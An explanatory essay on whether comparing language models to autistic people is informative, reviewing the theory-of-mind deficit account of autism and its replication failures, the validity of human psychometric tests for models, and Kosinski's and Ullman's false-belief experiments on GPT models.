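# Comparing language models to neurodivergent minds: what the analogies show and where they mislead

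## Theory of mind, neurodiversity and what an analogy can show

Many of the tests researchers use to judge whether language models understand people come from autism research or became well known through it. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. The tests are mostly short stories followed by a question. In a false-belief task, someone puts an object in one place and leaves, the object is moved while they are away, and the respondent has to predict where they will look for it when they return. In a faux pas test, the respondent has to notice that a speaker has unknowingly offended someone. Psychologists devised the false-belief task in the early 1980s to find out when children grasp that other people can be wrong. The Sally-Anne experiment of 1985 brought it into autism research, and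 in the 2020s researchers began giving the same stories to chatbots.

People call language models "autistic" or liken them to other neurodivergent minds partly because of that shared history and partly because of popular lists of supposedly shared traits. Whether the comparison is informative depends on exactly what the speaker is comparing, and several of the words have a looser meaning in everyday speech than in technical use.

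### Theory of mind and autism

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, intend or feel, and to use this to explain or predict what they do. Inferring those mental states is called mentalizing. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, connect theory of mind with empathy, with deception (which requires some understanding that beliefs can be false) and with adapting what one says to what a listener already knows. Someone may manage one of these and struggle with another, so a single test measures only a small part of theory of mind.

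Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour and developmental history. They usually use the criteria in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, which the US CDC sets out for children. A child must have persistent difficulties in all three of these areas: back-and-forth social exchange, nonverbal communication such as eye contact and gesture, and making, keeping and understanding relationships. The child must also show at least two of these four features: repetitive movements or speech, insistence on sameness, unusually intense or narrow interests, and unusually strong or weak reactions to sensory input. The clinician then records which of three levels of support the person needs and whether they also have an intellectual or language impairment. The criteria do not include theory of mind, so a low score on a false-belief task is not a criterion for autism, and a high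 score does not rule it out.

Autism is also a very broad category, covering people who speak little or not at all and people who lecture for a living. Before 2013, the manual had a separate label, Asperger disorder, for many of those with fluent speech and no intellectual impairment. In *Autism spectrum disorder* (2026), the developmental psychologist Uta Frith argues that the category has become too broad, and that people diagnosed in early childhood and people diagnosed in adolescence or later no longer share a common core. The UK's National Autistic Society replied in *Our response to Professor Dame Uta Frith's new paper* (2026) that proposals to divide autism into subtypes remain theoretical, have no clinical value at present and may add to stigma. *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010* leaves open whether diagnoses have risen because clinicians are recognising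 people they used to miss or because they have become over-inclusive. Either way, "like an autistic person" is vague unless the speaker specifies which autistic people and in what respect.

Neurodiversity means the variation among human minds, and also the view that this variation is not in itself a defect. In the first sense, it describes groups rather than individuals. A person is neurodivergent if their mind works differently from what their society treats as normal, whether from birth or through later change. The activist Kassiane Asasumasu coined "neurodivergent" as a broad term. *Fair foundations* applies it to autism, ADHD and dyslexia, but also to anxiety and the after-effects of brain injury, and notes that Viking raiders and present-day Canadians would disagree about what is normal. The idea of neurodiversity developed in online communities in the 1990s. Many writers still credit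 it to the sociologist Judy Singer alone, which Botha and colleagues set out to correct in 2024, according to *An annotated introductory reading list for neurodiversity*. Both words describe human beings, so applying them to software is an analogy.

A deficit account explains autism as the lack or impairment of an ability that other people have. In the best-known version, which Frith helped to develop, that ability is theory of mind. There are decent reasons for this view. Autism appears early in life, has a largely genetic basis and can leave a person in need of constant care, and medicine usually approaches such conditions by asking which mechanism has gone wrong. Frith adds that the neurodiversity view suits people diagnosed late far better than those diagnosed as small children, and that its advocates cannot consistently deny that autism is a disorder while using a disorder-based diagnosis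 to claim support. The neurodiversity view questions the standard against which autistic people are compared. On the scholar Nick Walker's premises, as *Cultures and cures* paraphrases them, a "normal" brain is a social construction in the way that a "right" ethnicity or culture would be, and much of what disables people lies in the barriers around them. *Developmental diversity* stresses that this is compatible with calling autism a disability. That partly answers Frith's charge of inconsistency, since a person may need support because their surroundings fit them badly. As for those with the highest support needs, Kapp (2023) argues in *Profound Concerns about "Profound Autism"* that minimally speaking autistic people can communicate, especially with responsive partners, and can advocate for themselves.

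The two sides agree on many of the difficulties that autistic people face, but disagree about whether those difficulties come from the person or from the fit between the person and everyone else. This dispute also affects the comparison with language models, because anyone who says that a model "lacks what autistic people lack" assumes that autistic people lack something and that researchers know what it is.

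### How a language model learns

Training begins with text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a common method that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a long list of numbers that represents its possible meanings. A series of layers then adjusts those numbers based on the surrounding text, so that "bat" loses its associations with animals if "baseball" came earlier. The network then assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and slightly adjusts the network's internal settings to make the right token more likely next time. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet.

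A network at this stage continues documents. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which shapes its manner, caution and helpfulness. They train it on examples of instructions with suitable responses. They also ask human raters to judge its outputs, and adjust it towards the kind of answer the raters prefer. Many recent models are also trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps with logical problems.

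Two features of this process matter for any comparison with people. First, the training text contains many stories about what characters know and want, and it may well contain published psychological tests with their answers. Second, a chatbot's manner reflects its developers' choices. If it sounds stiff, over-explicit or relentlessly polite, post-training is a possible explanation, and a more direct one than resemblance to a kind of human mind. None of this settles whether a model can represent what somebody believes. Keller and Eisenmann warn against concluding that a system trained on such a simple objective can't have anything like cognition, because predicting text well may require a network to develop abilities that nobody specified.

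### Three claims in one comparison

Someone who says language models are like autistic people may mean that the two get similar scores on tests, that similar processes go on inside them, or that other people treat them in similar ways. These claims need different evidence, and any one could be true while the others are false.

Similar scores are the easiest similarity to establish and the weakest evidence. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give an example from personality testing. On a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, human averages tend to lie near the middle of the scale. Such questionnaires also phrase some items in reverse, so a respondent who gives the same answer to every item will also score near the middle and look like an average person. Such a match confirms very little because it was unlikely to fail.

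It is far more ambitious to claim that an autistic person and a model reach an answer by the same inner process. Scores cannot establish this even among people, because some people use what psychologists call compensation, which means reaching the usual social answer by a different route, such as explicit reasoning where others rely on quick intuition. (Frith separates compensation from masking, which means hiding one's difficulties to blend in.) To learn about process, a researcher has to look at which errors respondents make, how their answers change when the wording changes and, in a model whose internals can be inspected, what happens when a component is switched off.

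The claim about treatment concerns the observers. For example, people may take an unfamiliar manner of speaking, in both autistic people and chatbots, as a sign that nobody is thinking behind it. They could be wrong about the person and right about the program. The parallel can hold even if nothing inside the two matches, so it is an analogy in the sense the psychologist Gentner (2025) uses in *Analogy*, where the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Studies of observers could support this parallel, but studies of how models score on false-belief tasks could not.

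### When one likeness supports another

In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided the features of an analogy into three kinds, partly using terms from John Maynard Keynes. The standard example, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, compares gas molecules with billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of features the two are known to share, such as mass. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as colour, which billiard balls have and gas molecules do not. The neutral analogy consists of features that nobody has checked yet, such as whether molecules scatter off one another as balls of a corresponding size would. Physicists found the comparison useful largely because the neutral analogy gave them questions to investigate.

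The positive column for language models and autistic people is short, and includes having taken some of the same tests. The negative column is long. Autistic people have bodies, childhoods and relationships, and they learned to speak among other people, whereas a model learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. How each arrives at its answers belongs mostly in the neutral column, because we don't yet know how similar the two processes are.

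Counting the likenesses between two things does not show that they are probably alike in one more way, so it cannot move features out of the neutral column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with an example from Peter Achinstein. The relation "same colour as" between swans has the same logical properties as the relation "congruent with" between line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this that congruent line segments do too.

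Hesse therefore set three conditions for arguments from analogy. The two cases must have observable similarities. In the better-known case, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature one hopes to carry over. And no essential property or causal relation of the better-known case may be known to be missing from the other. Later philosophers found these conditions too strict. Benjamin Franklin, for example, predicted that metal points would attract lightning because lightning shared a dozen other properties with laboratory electricity, though he knew of no cause connecting those properties to attraction by metal points. Which differences are essential also depends on the inference one wants to draw. Paul Bartha's more recent version keeps the core idea that a shared feature supports a further inference if the two features are clearly connected in the familiar case and no critical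 difference would break that connection in the new one. Even then, the inference usually yields only a hypothesis worth testing.

The argument that a model which fails a false-belief task must lack theory of mind, just as autistic people supposedly do, depends on two assumptions. The first is that failing the task reliably shows that an autistic person lacks the ability, which critics of the deficit account dispute. The second is that the same inference holds for a system with no childhood and a very different relation to language. Unless someone establishes both, the shared failure doesn't support the conclusion. A misleading analogy can also become entrenched, and researchers may then "construct… data that conform to it", as the encyclopedia quotes Stepan.

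### What a test score measures

Both sides of the comparison rest on tests, so the conclusions above depend on what those tests measure. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that a test must be reliable, meaning that it gives stable results, in order to be valid, but even a perfectly reliable test can measure the wrong thing.

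Psychologists validate a questionnaire for a particular population. They define a trait, write questions meant to reflect it, give them to a sample of, say, English-speaking adults, and check statistically whether the answers relate to each other as the theory predicts. That work gives the score its meaning, and it does not automatically apply to other kinds of respondents. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) uses the questionnaire item "I worry about the future" as an example. A model can endorse it, but human anxiety presupposes a self that persists through time and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current models have either.

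Measurement invariance is the narrower question whether the same score means the same thing in different groups or kinds of system. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives a case from software, where a prompt written to measure uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another. Sühr and colleagues use a standard statistical model to make the idea exact:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score on one question and ξ is the true level of the trait, which can't be observed directly. The factor loading λ measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait, α is a baseline for the question, and ε is noise. A test is invariant across two groups if respondents with the same ξ have the same chances of giving each answer in both groups. If α or λ differs between the groups, a gap in scores may come from the questions rather than the trait. This problem also arises between groups of people.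 A story with difficult grammar might measure mentalizing in one child and language in another, so comparing their scores would mislead.

Researchers disagree about how much invariance to require. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites researchers in cross-cultural psychology who consider the strict form too restrictive for comparing countries. Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Sühr and colleagues want them to stop interpreting models through human tests and to build new tests for AI systems. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) is less drastic, noting that a poor statistical fit may mean that the instrument suits the respondent badly, in which case researchers can redesign the instrument and keep the concept. Under both positions, anyone who interprets a model's score as they would a person's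 has to justify doing so.

People can also have an ability and fail a test of it, or pass the test without having the ability. A person who understands what others are thinking but cannot speak will fail a test that requires spoken answers; Kapp argues that minimally speaking autistic people need nonverbal tests for much the same reason. A student who has seen the exam paper in advance can give the right answers without understanding the subject. The *validity-guided workflow* uses the term "mechanistic substitution" for the corresponding worry about models, that they reach the correct answer by statistical pattern matching rather than by the psychological process the test presupposes.

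But an autistic person who compensates also reaches the answer in an unusual way, by working out what her friend is feeling through reasoning, and it would be odd to say that she therefore does not understand her friend. So an unusual method does not by itself disqualify a model. It matters more how well the method works when the story changes.

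## The 1985 false-belief experiment and the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind

The idea that autistic people lack a theory of mind goes back largely to one ten-page paper, *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985). The researchers wanted to explain why autistic children have social difficulties that their general intelligence does not predict. Leslie thought that understanding another person's belief draws on the same capacity as pretend play. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone, for example, has to keep the pretence separate from what she knows about bananas. Frith recalls in a recorded talk that this idea suggested a link to autism, because Lorna Wing and Judith Gould had already noted a lack of symbolic pretend play in autistic children. The three researchers therefore predicted that autistic children would struggle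 to work out what someone with a false belief would do.

### The Sally-Anne task

The team tested 61 children: 20 autistic children with an average age of almost twelve, 14 children with Down's syndrome who averaged about eleven, and 27 preschool children with no diagnosis who averaged about four and a half. The researchers also measured mental age, the age at which an average child gets the same score. On a vocabulary test, the autistic children had a mental age of about five and a half and the children with Down's syndrome about three. On a nonverbal test, the figures were about nine and six. The autistic children scored higher than those with Down's syndrome on both tests, so if only the autistic children failed the false-belief task, low general ability could not be the reason.

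Each child sat opposite an experimenter with two dolls, Sally and Anne, and first had to show that they knew which doll was which. Sally put a marble in her basket and left. Anne moved the marble to her own box. When Sally came back, the experimenter asked, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" A child who understands that Sally missed the move will point to the basket. The experimenter also asked two control questions, about where the marble really was and where it had been at the start. The experimenter then repeated the scene, but this time the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket.

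Every child answered the control questions correctly. On the belief question, 23 of the 27 preschoolers (85%) and 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome (86%) were right both times, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children (20%) were. The other 16 all pointed to where the marble really was. They had evidently followed and remembered the story, and they were not guessing. The researchers concluded that these children did not distinguish what they knew from what the doll knew, and called this a "specific deficit".

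The control questions rule out inattention and forgetting, but the belief question could simply be harder, since a child can answer the other two from sight or memory. In 1990, Debbie Zaitchik introduced a story of similar difficulty that involves no beliefs, as the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe explains in The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*. Sally takes a Polaroid of the ball in its first location, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. Autistic children generally did much better on this than on false beliefs, which supported the original interpretation. The match is imperfect, though, because the photograph correctly shows an earlier scene, whereas Sally is wrong about the present one.

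### From one experiment to "mindblindness"

The result gave researchers a precise hypothesis in a field that had few, and many studies followed. Baron-Cohen developed the hypothesis into a general account of autism, which he called "mindblindness" and set out in a 1990s book of that name. On this account, difficulty representing mental states appears early, when a toddler does not follow another person's gaze or play pretend games, and later disrupts conversation and friendship. The account was attractive because it explained many social and communication difficulties by one cause.

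The claim also had to account for the four autistic children who passed. Researchers responded with harder tests. *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” Test* (2015), a study of about 400 autistic adults, lists theory-of-mind tests by the age at which children usually pass them. Children usually pass first-order false-belief tasks, such as Sally-Anne, at about four, second-order tasks, which ask what one person thinks another person believes, at about six, and faux pas tests at about nine. Tests for older participants include the Strange Stories, which ask why a character told a white lie or said something ironic, and the Eyes Test, which shows 36 photographs of the eye region and offers four words for each person's state of mind. In the animated triangles test, participants describe moving shapes, and researchers score how much the descriptions attribute intentions to the shapes.

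Baron-Cohen repeatedly wrote that mindblindness was "universal in applying to all individuals on the autistic spectrum". He and others also described it as specific to autism. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, dispute both claims and the evidence behind them. They report that more than three quarters of the 500 articles ranked highest by Google Scholar for "theory of mind" and "autism" assert the deficit without offering original data.

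### Specificity and universality

Many children who are not autistic fail false-belief tasks. Gernsbacher and Yergeau list studies of children with specific language impairment, cerebral palsy, epilepsy and several genetic conditions, including Down's syndrome, although the children with Down's syndrome in the 1985 experiment did well. Deaf and blind children are also more likely to fail, as are children with no disability who have fewer siblings or live near fewer adult relatives. The findings about siblings and relatives suggest that experience of being and talking with other people affects the score. Baron-Cohen later accepted that the difficulty "may not be specific" to autism.

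This weakens theory of mind as an explanation of what distinguishes autism from other conditions, which is what the comparison group with Down's syndrome was included to test. It does not show that autistic children find the task easy, since different conditions can cause the same difficulty.

A fifth of the original autistic group passed, which was already evidence against a universal deficit, and later studies found many more autistic children and adults who did. Defenders of a universal deficit replied that these people must have reached the answers by some other route, using language or logic to "hack out" the solution. Gernsbacher and Yergeau find this implausible because autistic people have, on average, more trouble with communication than non-autistic people. That average is weak evidence, though, because the individuals who pass may well be the ones with the best language. The more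 serious problem with the defenders' reply is that no passing score could ever count against a universal deficit unless researchers can say in advance how a compensating person's answers would differ.

### Language ability

Both sides agree that language ability strongly affects performance on false-belief tests. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite studies in which comprehension of spoken language accounts for nearly half the variation in scores, and others in which vocabulary or grammar accounts for nearly three quarters. In some comparisons, vocabulary predicts a child's score better than whether the child is autistic. Since communication difficulties are part of the diagnosis, a test that depends on understanding sentences will produce a difference between autistic and non-autistic children even if both groups mentalize equally well.

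*The Role of Age and Verbal-Ability in the Theory of Mind Task-Performance* (Happé, 1995), a study from within the theory-of-mind tradition, combined data on 70 autistic participants, 34 participants with intellectual disabilities and 70 young children without a diagnosis. The young children had an even chance of passing two false-belief tasks at a verbal mental age of about four, while the autistic participants reached an even chance at about nine.

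Language therefore helps explain which autistic children pass, which the blanket claim that they lack a theory of mind cannot do. But if language were the full explanation, autistic and non-autistic children with the same verbal mental age should do equally well, and in Happé's data the autistic children did worse. They may solve the task by explicit verbal reasoning, which takes more language than the usual route. Another possibility is that the measure of verbal ability was too narrow. A child can recognise many single words and still struggle with a sentence such as "Where will Sally look for her marble?", so matching children on vocabulary does not necessarily match them on the language skills the task requires.

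A test without words would help to decide between these explanations. *Do children with autism have a theory of mind?* reports one, given to autistic children with little or no language and to children with specific language impairment. The autistic children did worse, as the researchers had predicted, which is good evidence that language is not the only cause, at least in that group. But the design relied on earlier reports that children with specific language impairment understand false beliefs normally, and Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite two studies in which such children fail the usual tasks. The two findings are compatible if those children fail because of how the tasks are worded.

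### Replication

The original team had tried its own test that avoided relying on language in 1986. Autistic children and comparison groups arranged four pictures to make a story. Some stories were mechanical, such as a rock rolling down a hill. Others depended on what a character did not know, such as one in which a boy takes a girl's teddy bear while she is smelling a flower. The 21 autistic children did almost perfectly on the mechanical stories and badly on those like the teddy bear story.

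Researchers usually express such a gap as an effect size, *d*:

d = (autistic group's mean − comparison group's mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. In the 1986 study, *d* was −1.71, which would put the average autistic child below about 95% of the comparison group. Gernsbacher and Yergeau found four published attempts to repeat the study directly. None reproduced the difference, and the pooled effect across the four was −0.04. In the original study, children without a diagnosis also got fewer than half of the supposedly simplest mechanical stories right, an odd result that nobody seems to have reproduced.

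For the Strange Stories, Gernsbacher and Yergeau report a pooled effect of −0.23 from more than a dozen replications, against −1.70 in the original studies. They treat the smaller figure as no different from zero because its 99.9% confidence interval, −0.479 to 0.021, includes zero. Psychologists normally use a 95% interval, which would run from roughly −0.38 to −0.08 and exclude zero. Their figures therefore suggest a small average difference on this test. The original difference, which was large enough that it could plausibly define a condition, did not replicate.

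The small samples in the founding studies help to explain the drop. Most had between 10 and 21 autistic participants, and with so few people a large effect can easily arise by chance and then attract attention because of its size. The evidence is less clear for false-belief tasks themselves. Gernsbacher and Yergeau quote a series of studies that found no difference between autistic and non-autistic participants, but they give no pooled estimate, so their list cannot show whether there is a difference across the whole literature.

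### Agreement between tests

If several tests measure one ability, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Gernsbacher and Yergeau averaged the correlation between the Strange Stories and the Eyes Test across 27 samples and got 0.089, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that the two tests share less than 1% of their variation. Correlations between other pairs of tests, including the Eyes Test and faux pas tests, were also often not statistically significant.

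Unreliable tests can make a real relation look weaker than it is. Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, found only ten studies that had examined the measurement properties of theory of mind tasks in autistic adults, so nobody can be very confident about how stable the scores are. But the correlation here would be weak even after correcting for poor reliability. If each test had a reliability of just 0.6, where 1 means no measurement error, the corrected correlation would be only about 0.15.

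A better defence comes from *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, a series of posts on a website that campaigns against facilitated communication, a discredited method in which a helper supports a disabled person's typing. The series argues that the tests may tap different aspects of theory of mind, all of which autistic people find difficult. It also points out that two of the studies cited as evidence that false-belief tasks disagree with each other included no autistic participants. That correction is fair, and theory of mind may indeed be a collection of skills. But if so, a low score on the Eyes Test tells us very little about whether someone can explain a white lie, and "lacks a theory of mind" does not refer to a single ability.

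### Prediction of social behaviour

Baron-Cohen described theory of mind as "the basic machinery for social engagement", which implies that test scores should predict how people get on with others. Gernsbacher and Yergeau list dozens of studies in which the scores did not significantly predict autistic traits, empathy, everyday social skills or relations with peers. In one such study, Baron-Cohen's own group used machine learning to divide 395 autistic adults by their performance on a theory-of-mind task. The better and worse performers differed reliably in language ability, but not in autistic traits or the severity of autism.

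A large study of the Eyes Test found a similar result. *Reading the mind in the eyes and cognitive ability in schizophrenia- and autism spectrum disorders* covers 1,227 people, 159 of them autistic. Within the autistic group, the correlation between test scores and autistic behaviour as rated by a trained observer was −0.08 and not significant. A later post in *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?* replies that other factors may hide the relation, including gender and executive function (the ability to plan, switch attention and hold back a response), and cites a study in which scores and autistic traits were closely related among autistic women. A list of non-significant results is also weaker evidence than a pooled estimate. Still, a supposed core difficulty ought to have a clearer effect on people's lives.

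Gernsbacher and Yergeau also cite 19 studies in which autistic people understood intentions, goals or desires. Autistic preschoolers recognised what an adult was trying to do and helped. In another study, researchers secretly filmed autistic adults in conversation, and the adults inferred a partner's thoughts and feelings as well as the control group did. These studies refute the claim, published by several well-known academics, that autistic people see others as mindless objects. They are weaker evidence against a narrow claim about false beliefs, because a child can see that somebody wants to open a cupboard without being able to predict where a misinformed person will look.

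### What the claim does to the person described

Yergeau (2013), in *Clinically Significant Disturbance*, examines the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind through rhetoric, the study of how people persuade and gain a hearing. Yergeau, who is autistic, begins the essay by describing an involuntary admission to a psychiatric ward during the author's second week as a university teacher. When Yergeau objected, the professionals attributed the objections to Yergeau's conditions, saying, "That's your autism talking."

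Yergeau argues that the theory-of-mind claim takes away autistic people's standing to dispute it. Suppose an autistic woman says that she does understand other people. Anyone who believes the claim can reply that she can't judge, because the claimed deficit extends to her understanding of her own mind. If she writes about her life, a psychologist may treat the writing as evidence of her limitations, as Yergeau says Happé did in early work on autobiographies by autistic people. Baron-Cohen's description of theory of mind as "one of the quintessential abilities that makes us human" makes the claim more serious, because it implies that a person said to lack the ability is less than fully human.

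This argument is a valid objection to how people have defended the deficit account, but it does not by itself refute the account, since a harmful claim can still be true. Autistic people's reports about what they notice and infer are fallible, as everyone's are, but they are evidence about autistic minds. When supporters use the account to dismiss those reports as symptoms, they shield it from some of the most relevant evidence against it.

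### The revised account and the dispute of 2026

Few researchers now defend the claim in its original form. In *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) rejects both a strong version, that autistic people lack a theory of mind, and a weak one, that they often have difficulty with it. The argument relies on the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that a research programme degenerates when its supporters keep adjusting it to account for failures instead of using it to predict anything new. LaCroix argues that the move to ever harder tests fits this description, and that continued loyalty to the programme makes it pseudoscience.

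The three researchers who wrote the 1985 paper published a joint reply with thirteen colleagues. In *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in ‘theory of mind’?*, Baron-Cohen, Radecki, Allison and colleagues (2026) argue that LaCroix ignores a "staggering number of meta-analyses", studies that pool the results of many others. They conclude that autistic people have "degrees of disability" in theory of mind on average, compared with the general population. This claim is much more modest than universal mindblindness, and there is evidence for it. In *Do animated triangles reveal a marked difficulty among autistic people with reading minds?*, Wilson pooled 33 papers and found a medium-sized difference on the animations that call for mentalizing. Wilson also found a small difference on the control animations, which don't call for it, so some of the gap may not come from mentalizing. In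 the Eyes Test study of 1,227 people, the autistic group scored 0.37 standard deviations below the controls, and 0.44 below them after the researchers adjusted for IQ.

An effect of 0.37 is large enough to note, but the two groups' scores still overlap a great deal. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen autistic person would outscore a randomly chosen non-autistic person about 40% of the time.

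The two camps also disagree about the harder tests. Green (2024), in *Investigating visual perspective taking and belief reasoning in autistic adults*, notes that common mentalizing tasks may be too easy for adults. If nearly everyone gets full marks, the test cannot reveal a difference, so trying a harder one is reasonable. Gernsbacher and Yergeau see a "methodological arms race", in which researchers assume the deficit and discard any test that does not find it. A new test is legitimate only if its designers have some evidence, other than autistic people's lower scores, that it measures mentalizing.

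That evidence is often missing. *The theory of mind hypothesis of autism*, from the London autism research centre CRAE, summarises a 2025 critique by the psychologists Long, Catmur and Bird, who argue that some tests mix inferring mental states with recognising emotions. Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying emotions that is separate from autism, could therefore explain the group difference. Other tests have no independently correct answer, because a triangle has no real intention and the answer key for a photograph usually rests on agreement among judges. Long, Catmur and Bird prefer a test based on filmed practice job interviews, because researchers can compare a viewer's guess with what the people in the interview reported. They also propose that accuracy depends on knowing how minds vary. This would help explain why non-autistic people often misread autistic people too, a pattern described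 in Damian Milton's work on the double empathy problem.

This critique limits what the meta-analyses can establish, because pooling studies reduces random error but does not correct a fault they all share. The evidence for an average difference in scores is therefore stronger than the evidence for an average difference in the ability. LaCroix's verdict of pseudoscience goes further than this critique requires, since defenders have narrowed their claim in response to evidence and some of their results, such as those from the nonverbal false-belief test, still need explaining. *Why Does the Theory-of-Mind Paradigm of Autism Persist?* (Malinowska, Petrolini and Serpico, 2026) offers a less accusatory explanation for the paradigm's survival. The data are open to more than one interpretation, the structure of research networks helps keep an established idea in place, and everyone benefits from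 having standard tests.

### "Autistic" as shorthand

The strong claim still appears in other fields. The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* opens with a recent talk on animal minds, in which the speaker introduced theory of mind as the capacity that autistic people lack. The philosopher Joe Gough has argued that such remarks conflate different things, because the capacity researchers say animals lack is not the one they say autistic people lack. Gough would drop the term altogether. Yu and Wellman (2022) replied to that proposal in *All Humans Have a 'Theory of Mind'*, a title that contradicts the speaker's definition.

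LaCroix discussed the connection between autism and language models in a June 2026 lecture, *Les autistes et les machines*, which begins with a 2024 research article on theory of mind in such models. Someone who calls a model "autistic" because it fails to track a character's belief is relying on the strong version of the deficit account, which even Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith no longer defend. The weaker version claims only an average difference, with 40% of comparisons going the other way, so it does not give "autistic" a meaning that could describe a single system.

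Differences in language ability further weaken the comparison between autistic people and language models. An autistic child may fail the Sally-Anne task because the question is hard to follow. Language models are best at processing sentences, so the same wrong answer from a model would probably need a different explanation. Researchers comparing the two should name the test, report results for both the control and belief questions, and say which autistic people took it and how well they understood the language.

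## False-belief and faux pas tests given to language models

The debate over whether language models have a theory of mind took off in early 2023 with Michal Kosinski's paper *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. Kosinski, of Stanford University, gave 40 false-belief tasks to a series of models. Those from before 2020 solved almost none. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as a six-year-old child, and a version of GPT-3.5 from November 2022 solved 90%. Nobody had trained these models to track beliefs. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have come as a by-product of learning to predict text, because stories are full of characters who believe different things, and keeping track of those beliefs would help a model predict the next word.

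### Kosinski's forty tasks

Half of the tasks followed the Sally-Anne plot from the 1985 experiment, with new characters and objects. The other half used a plot that psychologists call "unexpected contents". In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label but does not look inside. The model had to complete one sentence about what was in the bag and, in a fresh session, another about what Sam believed.

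Anyone who assumes that the character in such a story is always wrong will get the belief question right without considering what the character knows. On reviewers' advice, Kosinski therefore reworded the stories and added three true-belief versions of each. In one, Sam looks inside the bag; in another, the label is correct; and in the third, a cousin phones to tell her what is in it. Each task also included a reversed version of all four stories, with the popcorn and the chocolate swapped. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 questions correctly.

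The changes lowered the older models' scores much more than GPT-4's. The January 2022 model fell from 70% to 5%. The November 2022 model fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski reworded the stories, and to 20% when he also counted the true-belief versions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, fell from 95% to 75%. Kosinski takes this as a sign that GPT-4 was not relying on the same shortcut.

The published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), equates GPT-4's 75% with the performance of six-year-olds. The comparison is rough and in one respect unfair to GPT-4, which had to answer 16 questions correctly to solve each task, whereas studies of children rarely require so many. A respondent who got each question right 98% of the time, with errors occurring at random, would solve only about 72% of the tasks (0.98¹⁶). But GPT-4 failed more often on one type of task,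 solving 18 of the 20 unexpected-contents tasks and only 12 of the 20 based on the Sally-Anne plot.

Kosinski also reports a correlation of 0.98 between models' scores on the two kinds of task, and infers that one underlying ability drives both. This is weak evidence, because the 11 models ranged from some that solved nothing to GPT-4, and across such a wide range the scores on almost any two language tests would rise together. In a letter to the journal, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for more controls of the kind used in animal research, where scientists try to rule out simpler explanations such as associative learning before crediting an animal with theory of mind.

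### The transparent bag

Kosinski had added the true-belief versions partly in response to critics of the first paper, the best known of whom was the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed details in two of the original stories so that the character should no longer hold a false belief. He then gave the altered stories to the November 2022 model, which had done best in Kosinski's first paper.

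In one alteration, the bag still contains popcorn and no chocolate, and its label still reads "chocolate", but it is now made of transparent plastic, and the story includes the fact that you can see what is inside. Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label. The model had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". The answer should be "popcorn", because Sam can see it. The model gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. For the original bag, it gave "chocolate" 99%.

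The model did better on a second sentence about the same bag, which said that Sam was delighted to have found it and left the model to fill in what Sam loved eating. It correctly favored "popcorn" (58%) over "chocolate" (36%). Ullman had at first reported an error here too, but later traced it to a stray extra space in the prompt, which had been enough to make "chocolate" the likelier word.

Ullman tried seven other alterations. The model still predicted that Sam would expect chocolate when she could not read, when a friend had told her about the popcorn and she believed the friend, and even when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the other story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. The model predicted that John would look in the wrong place even when the containers were transparent, when the cat was on top of each container instead of inside it,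 and when Mark had phoned John to say that he was going to move the cat. The model also gave a 99% probability that Mark, who had moved the cat himself, thought it was still in the basket.

Ullman argues that such failures should not simply be averaged with the successes. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplications correctly but completely fails on 213 × 261, the sensible conclusion is that it has memorised answers, not that it is 99% able to multiply. Kosinski replies that eight examples built from two stories cannot show how often a model fails, and that a model may get the transparent bag wrong because it does not understand transparency. The older model's sharp drop in performance on Kosinski's own true-belief versions supports Ullman's conclusion that its method was not general. But Kosinski is right that a wrong answer does not show which step went wrong.

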